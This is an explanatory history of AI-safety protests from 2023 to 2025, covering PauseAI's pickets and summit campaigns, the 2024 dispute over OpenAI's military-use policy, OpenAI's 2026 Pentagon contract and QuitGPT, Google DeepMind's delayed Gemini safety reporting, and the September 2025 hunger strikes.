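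PauseAI and its allies made that request at protests on 21 October. The organisers' call, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London and The Hague. Another organiser promised hundreds of people in eight countries. Both figures date from the day before, so they don't show how many people attended.

The British government was about to host the first international AI Safety Summit, and the protesters wanted the summit to lead to a global moratorium. In their call, they complained that no legislation then in draft would prevent or even delay superintelligence, and blamed lobbying by AI companies. In *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), Stewart said that the government seemed to be taking the matter seriously compared with other governments, but that protesters had to keep saying it was not doing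 enough.

On 1 November, PauseAI protested outside the summit at Bletchley Park. A sympathetic group, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), used a small billboard campaign in London to call for a pause in scaling up AI.

Within six months of the first pickets, governments had held the kind of summit the protesters requested but had not agreed to a pause. The pickets probably deserve little credit for the summit. Members of the European Parliament had called for an international conference on AI in April, before PauseAI's first protest, and Altman himself was publicly proposing an international agency for the most advanced systems.

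### Whether AI safety people should protest at all

Many of the early protesters came from AI safety or the technology industry, as did some of their sharpest critics. An early argument for protest, *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, took as its model the climate movement, in which researchers first warned of a danger and a determined group of followers then built organisations around the warning.

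Elmore's reason for protesting had more to do with sincerity. She argued that people expect anyone who knows of a threat to the whole world to protest, and she had doubted the AI safety community's commitment because it did not. Passers-by immediately understand that protesters find something unacceptable, which a long blog post on the pros and cons may never get across. She had also seen polls, published after the Future of Life Institute's letter, in which most respondents favoured a pause. She cried with happiness at the results, because they meant that researchers no longer had to solve the problem without the public's help.

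The October call also made the practical argument that neither money nor intellectual support could replace people who turn up in person. One more person makes a visible difference when a movement can gather only five.

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had attended the Meta protest with a sign that read only "Careful Now". He told Elmore he doubted he could be confident enough in any policy to shout for it. He thought any given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so demanding it felt almost dishonest. By the end of their conversation he accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but he still doubted that campaigning for a pause would help, because politics so often produces the opposite of what people intend.

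Elmore answered that the public takes a slogan less literally than that. She said people who hear "Pause AI" mostly learn that AI is dangerous and that they can support a feasible alternative. This is a good defence of the slogan, but it leaves the details of any law to someone else. One organiser of the October protest had told her that he was surer of the value of advocating a pause than of the pause itself, which is an uncomfortable position for a movement that asks governments to take its demand literally.

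Miles also worried about mixing arguments. He thinks most technology turns out well and that AGI is a special case, because it might pursue its own goals instead of people's. He said a campaigner who gives three reasons for concern lets opponents answer the weakest and appear to win. The pickets had mixed arguments in roughly this way. Outside UCL, Stewart spoke of jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation before existential threats. Elmore was not sure that this hurt. She thought people have many good reasons to want a pause, and a campaign need not confine itself to one.

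His deepest objection came from a fear that people who argue to win start to believe their own simplifications. He compared careful reasoning about AI to work in a semiconductor clean room, and political campaigning to mud wrestling. Elmore thought that people could switch between reasoning and campaigning, and that her colleagues were "often quite paranoid" about contamination. She added that nobody was protesting because it was easy or fun.

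Readers of the dialogue raised more strategic objections. One expected a cruder message to lose the support of machine-learning engineers and encourage politicians to make empty gestures, when quieter policy work was already getting results. The same reader feared that if campaigners crippled AI progress, the country that cared least about safety would build AGI. PauseAI wanted a global pause partly for that reason. Another reader replied that nobody had ever steered governments precisely, so a rough push to slow AI down might be enough.

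Elmore suspected that the biggest obstacle to advocacy was people's fear of hurting their job prospects if the labs disliked the protests, though she said she didn't know whether the fear was justified.

Miles ended up wanting other people to protest but not wanting to do it himself. Neither side had much evidence. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023), which drew lessons from European campaigns against genetically modified crops, noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests worked. The pickets of 2023 could do little to settle the question, since they were probably too small to do either the good Elmore hoped for or the damage her critics feared.

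### When protesters first went to Anthropic

PauseAI's list of protests, which ends with the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, includes none at Anthropic. The milestones in *About Us*, which continue to June 2025 and include protests at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not mention Anthropic either. Both lists could have omitted a small picket by another group. The first clearly recorded protest at Anthropic's offices is the hunger strike that Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began in September 2025.

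OpenAI and Microsoft were more obvious places than Anthropic for a small protest in 2023, because OpenAI had the most capable model and Microsoft was paying for much of its work. The activists did know about Anthropic. PauseAI's press release for the Brussels protest quoted Jaan Tallinn, whom it described as Anthropic's lead investor, as saying he had met nobody in the AI labs who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%.

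## The 2024 protest over OpenAI's military-use policy

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and Sam Kirchner's group No AGI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. They wanted OpenAI to stop developing AGI and to end its new relationship with the Pentagon. Dozens of people came, many more than at the pickets of May 2023. Afterwards, people in the AI safety community argued about whether the organisers had misled the public.

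### The policy change

OpenAI's usage policy sets rules for people who use ChatGPT and its other services. Until 10 January 2024, it banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI rewrote the policy without announcing it. The new version had a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer included "military and warfare".

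The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) drew attention to the deletion. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the outlet that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said the policy barred any use of OpenAI's technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons or injure people. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI had also rewritten the policy because it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

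Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and obeying the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined.

On 16 January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) cited Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, as saying that the company was helping DARPA with tools to secure open-source software and had held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. PYMNTS quoted her as saying that the old policy had contained "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought this would rule out such projects.

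### The protest

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had begun planning a general protest at OpenAI about six weeks in advance. When the Pentagon story broke, she based the protest's "small ask" on it, meaning a specific demand that gives journalists a reason to cover an event. The "big ask" was still a pause, and Elmore expected most onlookers to notice only that demand.

The protest's publicity gave much more prominence to the smaller demand, which concerned military work. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco* preserves the event page, which has a section headed "Stop working with the Pentagon!" There the organisers described the deletion of "military and warfare" from OpenAI's policy, said the company would be taking on the Pentagon as a client, and demanded that it accept no military clients. They argued that nobody could trust a company whose safety boundaries could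 be "revised out of convenience".

The protesters gathered late on a Monday afternoon, as employees were leaving, and urged OpenAI's engineers to quit their work on advanced AI, according to VentureBeat. Elmore repeated PauseAI's call for a global pause. Kirchner opposed AGI even if it were safe, because he thought people would lose the meaning they find in work. In the statement that circulated with WIRED's report, PauseAI US later said it had been the main organiser and had applied its usual rules of conduct.

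Elmore told VentureBeat that OpenAI's policies were pointless if they never stopped it from doing what it wanted. She said Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out the board couldn't. Her complaint about self-regulation did not depend on what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the protesters. VentureBeat's report includes no response from the company, so the explanations OpenAI gave in January are the closest thing to an answer.

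### Did the publicity mislead people?

Mikhail Samin, who was campaigning for a moratorium on advanced AI, attended the protest with his own sign and then criticised its publicity on the Effective Altruism Forum. *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024) argued that readers would think OpenAI had changed its rules in order to work on military uses of AI. Samin wrote that the next day he told three participants what the work really was, and that all three were surprised but would have been happy to join a general protest against OpenAI's recklessness. He also wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they feared the work might help Israel. These are one critic's reports of a few conversations, but they are the only evidence of how the protesters understood the message.

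His best point is that the organisers didn't say what OpenAI's work for the Pentagon was. Their event page did not mention cybersecurity or veterans, although Bloomberg had reported both almost four weeks before the protest. A commenter called Jason noted that the sentence about the Pentagon came straight after the one about "military and warfare", so an ordinary reader would connect them. VentureBeat repeated the omission when it reported that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client, but The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* mentioned cybersecurity.

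Elmore largely conceded this in the comments on Samin's post. She wrote that she might have suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what a newcomer does not know. She had not expected people to assume that the work involved combat or weapons, and her proofreaders, who also knew the subject well, had not warned her.

Samin was also right that OpenAI still banned using its services for weapons, which the event page did not mention. Elmore said she had mentioned the ban elsewhere, when asking how anyone could know that the next policy change would not lift it too.

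Elmore's original press release said that OpenAI had changed its 2018 charter, when it had changed only its usage policy. She had made the same mistake in conversation, and The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, recorded before the protest, has a section titled "A Change In OpenAI's Charter". Elmore was horrified when she noticed the error. She spent hours tracking down copies, added a note to the corrected versions and told the protesters in their group chat.

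Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake, and his complaint was about the corrected text. Elmore at first thought he was still attacking her over the charter, so for much of their early exchange they were arguing about different things. She later agreed that she should have reconsidered the rest of the text when she corrected that word, and she removed the language that accused OpenAI of hypocrisy.

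Samin's argument about contracts is less convincing. He pointed out that a usage policy governs a service open to the public and would not have prevented OpenAI from signing a separate agreement with the Pentagon. A commenter who helps run LessWrong agreed. He wrote that terms of service are mostly promises users make to a company, and that LessWrong itself makes exceptions to its limits on automated requests.

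That is probably correct as a matter of law, but it does not fit well with what OpenAI said at the time. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it was "not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed projects like the one with DARPA, and that the update gave the company "the ability to have these discussions". This statement and Makanju's remark about a blanket prohibition show that OpenAI treated the old wording as an obstacle to working with the military, so the organisers could fairly say that the company had removed one.

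Samin's argument also weakens his own point about weapons. If a separate contract could always bypass the usage policy, the policy's remaining ban on weapons would not have stopped OpenAI from agreeing to build them for the Pentagon. At most, the ban was evidence of what the company intended in early 2024.

Elmore's main defence was that harmless work for the military is "a foot in the door" for more, so it made sense to object before weapons were involved. That argument is reasonable, but it did not appear in the publicity. She also said that advocates cannot keep adding text as people do on LessWrong. This is a weak defence, because "OpenAI has started with cybersecurity, and we fear weapons will follow" is short enough for a flyer, and Samin had suggested similar wording on 31 January.

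### Misleading and deceiving

Jason called the flyer "significantly misleading" but declined to call it deceptive, because deception requires an intention to mislead. He suggested that Samin call it misleading too, but Samin kept the stronger word. Samin at first said he was accusing the community as a whole, not Elmore personally, but he later came to think she had known the message was misleading.

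Samin's evidence is a warning he sent Elmore on 31 January that people without the context might take "taking the Pentagon as a client" to mean helping with offensive operations. The warning makes the omission harder to excuse. Elmore said she had found his criticisms confusing and took them as a request for more detail than a short text could hold. She and Samin also disagree about what they told each other privately before the protest. The public evidence supports the charge that the publicity misled people, but it doesn't prove that Elmore meant to deceive them.

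Samin wanted the effective altruism community to create safeguards, such as outside fact-checking of public statements. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruism organisation and would not submit to the community's mechanisms, though she planned to have her first employee check everything it published. Jason's more practical suggestion was to show drafts to people from different parts of the intended audience. That would probably have caught the problem, since Elmore's proofreaders already knew what the work was.

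One reader dismissed the dispute as a "storm in a teacup", and the harm seems to have been small. But Jason thought advocates of a pause had more to lose from such mistakes than the companies. If people conclude that both sides are spinning the facts, he wrote, they will probably do nothing, which suits whichever side has more power. The LessWrong commenter, who had attended an earlier PauseAI protest, stayed away from this one partly because of the messaging. He worried that organisers would count his presence as support for unrelated causes.

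Since the Meta protest, Elmore had preferred a broad call for a pause. At OpenAI she again added a narrow demand because it was topical, and people misread it again.

### From cybersecurity to classified systems

OpenAI's military business grew over the next two years. By October 2024 it was pitching its products to the armed forces and had hired an executive from Palantir, a data company with many military contracts (Fortune, 2024). It later won a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that would seldom decline a request, according to records The Intercept obtained by suing the government (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final contract (Direct Message News, 2026, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a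 $200M contract*).

The much larger controversy began on 27 February 2026. Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon, had refused to remove restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified systems.

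OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the same terms, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that it had further protection because the models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety systems, and not on weapons.

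### The chalk protest and QuitGPT

That evening, 28 February, people began chalking messages on the pavement outside OpenAI's headquarters. The messages included "Show the contract" and "Please don't help the government spy on Americans", according to Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties*.

Some OpenAI employees shared these worries. Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that one researcher publicly doubted whether the deal was worth it, and another wanted independent lawyers to examine the wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the deal, as Marx (2026) reported for NPR. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

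On 2 March OpenAI announced new contract language against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the surveillance terms were a significant improvement but that the new language did not address autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The chalk may have added to the pressure, but its effect can't be measured because staff, customers and lawyers were all complaining at the same time.

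A larger protest followed on 3 March under the name QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put the crowd at about three dozen, while Snappr News counted 50 to 75. Protesters chanted against a "robot war" and wrote "Quit your job!" on the street. Protester Niki Dupuis told Local News Matters (2026) that the amended deal gave her no confidence that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

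Most of the people Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal Claude customers. Their concerns ranged from data centres and billionaires to human extinction. Some could recite details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two. The crowd was very different from one that wanted to stop all frontier development, but David Krueger, a computer science professor who fears extinction, hoped to turn it into a broad coalition against AI.

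QuitGPT had started before the Pentagon deal. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, many organisers were reacting to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while others were reacting to US immigration authorities using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. TechRadar reported more than 17,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions, and Futurism put the campaign's support at over 700,000.

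FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants after the deal, counting people who had only shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. The organisers later claimed 4.5 million in *Raving Against the Machine*. Some customers clearly did react, since Snappr News reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, but uninstalling an app is not the same as cancelling a subscription.

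### What the 2026 contract means for the 2024 dispute

Elmore correctly warned that cybersecurity would lead OpenAI to deeper military work. Two years later, the company was supplying the Pentagon's classified systems. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, for a new national security role, according to *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026).

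It is much less clear that the policy change or the DARPA project led to the 2026 contract. OpenAI got the chance to make the deal when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and other companies without OpenAI's history reached similar agreements. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google DeepMind staff in London sought union recognition in May 2026, partly to end military use of Google's AI. The Pentagon's demand for AI may explain these agreements better than any one company's rules do.

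The later contract also does not make the 2024 publicity accurate. Anyone who read the event page that February and thought OpenAI was building weapons was mistaken about what the company was known to be doing.

Samin was right about how the contracts would work. The terms that matter in 2026 are in a negotiated agreement, and the argument over them had little to do with the public usage policy. But this also shows that the old weapons ban offered little reassurance. The 2024 policy banned users from developing or using any weapons, while the published terms of the 2026 contract restrict only certain autonomous ones.

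Neither episode shows whether people worried about extinction should campaign against military contracts. The LessWrong commenter saw little reason to think that working with the military made extinction much more likely, or that ending such work would make it less likely. Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon for years before it became the boycotters' preferred alternative.

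## Protests over safety commitments, May 2024 to August 2025

On 13 May 2024, three months after the protest over OpenAI's military policy, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries to demand a pause in AI development. A year later, it held what it called its biggest protest yet, over the much narrower issue of whether Google had published enough safety information about one model, and whether it had done so soon enough.

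### The protests before the Seoul summit

The May 2024 protests came a week before governments and AI companies met in Seoul for the second international AI summit. About 20 people protested outside Britain's science and technology department in London, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). They wanted governments to freeze work on new frontier models and let it continue only if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations.

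About a dozen people protested at OpenAI in San Francisco on the day it announced a more advanced model. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." KQED's *As OpenAI unveils big update, protesters call for pause* reported that the company did not return a request for comment. The protesters were also appealing to politicians who were about to meet in Seoul. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI said the 22 people in the room there were the only ones with the power to stop the AI race.

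### What the companies promised

The summit produced no pause. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul commitments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The promises are voluntary. Four of the eight numbered paragraphs matter most here, as they appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents:

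- **Paragraph I:** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate".
- **Paragraph IV:** They will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.
- **Paragraph VII:** They will "provide public transparency" about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
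- **Paragraph VIII:** They will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics, help to assess the risks.

The companies also affirmed in the preamble that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses.

Paragraph IV comes closest to what the protesters wanted, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, and judges whether it has crossed them. The text gives no deadline for reporting on a new model and does not define deployment. Companies may revise their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic later changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

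PauseAI continued to direct its demands at governments. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed protests in 18 cities, from Trondheim to N'Djaména. The group complained that the organisers had left very little time for safety, and repeated its call for a treaty. Some of these protests were very small. PauseAI's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia* recorded 13 attendees. Stop AI was more confrontational and blockaded OpenAI's doors that month.

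PauseAI had little prospect of a quick AI law in Britain. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that year, said he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration, according to TIME. PauseAI could still appeal to the companies' own promises, and in March Google gave it a reason to do so.

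### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a company describes how it built and tested a model. Fortune reported the omission two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and would publish more, but did not answer questions about whether the British or American government's safety institute had evaluated the model.

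On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was delayed because the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback. She said Google would publish the card when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and had only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments. The card said that a detailed technical report would come after the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

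On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It now mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025).

### Whether Google broke its promises

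PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, accused the company of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I and of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII.

The first accusation is the weaker one. Under paragraph I, companies must assess a model before deploying it, but they don't have to publish the assessment by then, and the words "as appropriate" give them a lot of discretion over outside evaluations. Google said it had tested the model in advance, and nobody seems to have produced evidence otherwise. PauseAI's complaint about the delay fits paragraph VII better. Google could answer that paragraph VII has no deadline either, and it doesn't, but a safety report is much less useful to the public once the model is widely available.

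Calling the release experimental is a weak defense for Google, because the Seoul commitments contain no exception for experiments and a model that anyone can use is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word.

PauseAI has a stronger case on paragraph VIII, which lacks paragraph VII's exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. The words "if at all" meant that Google could have complied by stating that no government had taken part. Yet it did not answer Fortune's direct question in April, and PauseAI found that none of the reports published by June named the outside testers or mentioned governments. Google's best defence would be that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list for every model. On that reading "explicitly" is too strong, but Google still left a simple question about its most capable model unanswered for months.

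An older pledge fits PauseAI's complaint better than the Seoul commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report, including its safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than existing models. Nolan and Kahn judged that this pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI mentioned it but based its campaign on the Seoul commitments, perhaps because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

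PauseAI also overstated the Seoul commitments at first. In a draft of its protest page, the group wrote that Google had pledged rigorous testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release". The published page has the more accurate wording that Google would consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate". Three days before the protest, Foot reported the stronger version in the local press, writing that, according to the group, companies had promised to let independent bodies test models before release. As with the Pentagon flyer in 2024, PauseAI's complaint was reasonable without the overstatement.

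### The protest at Google DeepMind

About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross on the evening of Monday 30 June 2025, though PauseAI had expected more than 100. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* later reported "just a few dozen". Only two men had picketed there in 2023, and one of them, Joseph Miller, was now the director of PauseAI UK. PauseAI had brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to London that month for its first training conference, and many of the protesters probably came from that group.

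The protesters staged a mock trial of the company on its doorstep. They had three demands, which the group set out in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025):

1. Google should define deployment so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timetable for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. It should state, for each model, which government agencies and other outsiders tested it, and exactly when.

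The group still described a moratorium on frontier AI as its ultimate goal, though it acknowledged that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to account when the systems are far more dangerous. The worry is plausible, but it assumes that a habit of publishing reports would survive much stronger commercial pressure.

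In person, the protesters talked about much more than model cards. Louis Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress on AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, told a local reporter that AI would kill everyone unless governments regulated it, and that AI companies should be regulated at least as much as hairdressers. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, said Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", and also spoke about law graduates struggling to find work. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* includes both protesters' remarks. It explains the accusation about Seoul, but opens with the warning that everybody could be wiped out.

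Google DeepMind gave the newspaper the same statement before and after the protest. It said it was committed to developing AI safely and that it continued to "evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. It did not respond to any of the three demands.

### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Of these, 14 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Four civil society organisations also supported the letter.

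The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, compared the experimental release to a car maker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

Google DeepMind seems not to have published a reply to the signatories, but it did answer journalists. It told Fortune and TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that its outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public, which was not clear from its general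 statement.

These answers met part of the third demand. The company had finally explained who was involved, which also brought it closer to complying with paragraph VIII. It did not define deployment or give a timetable for future reports.

There is strong evidence that the letter grew out of the same campaign as the protest. PauseAI organised both, and the letter repeats the protest's three demands word for word. PauseAI also reused its earlier timeline and conclusions in a background paper for the letter. But none of this shows that the protest persuaded anyone to sign. A more direct explanation is that PauseAI's volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, which they could have done without protesting first. The protest may have kept those volunteers motivated, but nobody appears to have measured that.

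PauseAI UK has since pointed out that, a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. Given the timing, embarrassment over the earlier answer may have played a part, but Google had also shared earlier Gemini models with the institute, so it may have been returning to its usual practice. Several of the MPs who signed the letter also spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise.

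### Why the narrower accusation worked differently

The letter to Hassabis mentioned estimates of a 10% chance of human extinction, but it asked only for definitions, dates and names. A politician could sign it while doubting both that the danger is grave and that stopping frontier AI is feasible, whereas signing a call to stop would mean accepting both. The signatories PauseAI UK quoted, including Browne and Kidron, talked about transparency and broken promises, not a pause. Bankston had made the same criticism in April, independently of PauseAI.

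Journalists could also check the accusation by comparing a model's release date with the date on its model card, as Fortune had done before PauseAI planned its protest. A company facing a demand to stop can reply that its rivals would carry on, or say nothing, as OpenAI did in May 2024. The argument about rivals doesn't answer a question about who tested a model. Google still brushed that question aside in April and again in June, and gave a specific answer only when TIME was about to publish the complaint with 60 lawmakers' names attached.

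PauseAI could have accused other companies too. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, its research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", and safety researchers criticised Meta's report on Llama 4 as too thin. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. That is a sensible reason for a group based in London, but it makes the choice of Google little evidence of which company had the worst record.

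Like the New York museum, Google could meet the protesters' demands without giving up its main work. This made the demands easier to support, but it limited what they could achieve for people who want a pause, because Google could meet all three and still train its next model at the same speed. Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed "real regulation" instead.

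## The hunger strikes of September 2025

Three days after PauseAI UK published its letter to Demis Hassabis, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted 30 days. During that month, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London, and Samuel Shadrach fasted in India and broadcast it on YouTube. The strikers numbered each day of their strikes, so most of the dates can be worked out even where news reports disagree.

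| Striker | Where | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September | About 30 September | 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | 11 September | 7 days |
| Denys Sheremet | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 7 or 8 September | 23 September | 16 days |
| Samuel Shadrach | India, on YouTube | Between about 11 and 14 September | Unknown | At least 13 days |

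### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic

Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, had owned a jewellery business in Florida and said he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about advanced AI. Zhou (2025) writes in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco Calling for Stop to AI Development* that he moved to San Francisco in 2022. Morgan writes that he first came in 2024, after meeting Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. The later date is more likely, because PauseAI did not exist until May 2023 and Reichstadter spent part of 2022 protesting in Miami and Washington.

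For one of those protests, in April 2022, he went on hunger strike outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that she declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* puts the fast at 14 days, while Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025) puts it at 15 and says he felt at the end that he could have kept going. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights.

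He told Morgan that he had first worried about very powerful AI in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear more concrete. By September 2025 he had been arrested for chaining OpenAI's doors shut and had left Stop AI. But he still explained the group's founding principle and recommended its website in an interview on the sixteenth day of his strike, *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*. The strike seems to have been his own idea, and he began it alone.

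His last meal was chicken and pasta on the evening of 31 August. After that, he said, he took only water, electrolytes and vitamins. He sat near the entrance with a folding chair and a blackboard on which he counted the days of the strike. On the eighth day he was drinking from a bottle that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him, according to *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*.

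He also wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Reports disagree about when and how he delivered the letter. Business Insider reports him saying that he took it to Amodei's desk on the first day, while The San Francisco Standard says that he gave it to a security guard in the lobby that day. Zhou gives the date as 2 September. The first of September was Labor Day, a US public holiday, so a guard may well have been the only person there to take it. Reichstadter described the contents consistently. He asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted him to explain face to face why he had the right to put society in danger.

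His public statement, posted on X on 3 September and soon copied to LessWrong, is broader. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces the statement, in which he calls on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop, to repair harm the company has already done, and to make sure society knows about the danger. He also asks anyone else who understands the risk to speak up, and urges readers to "act as if this emergency is real."

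Other people visited him. On 12 September, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him at a protest about immigration policy, told The San Francisco Standard that she might start a hunger strike too. She worried mostly about jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use. There seems to be no record of whether she did start one.

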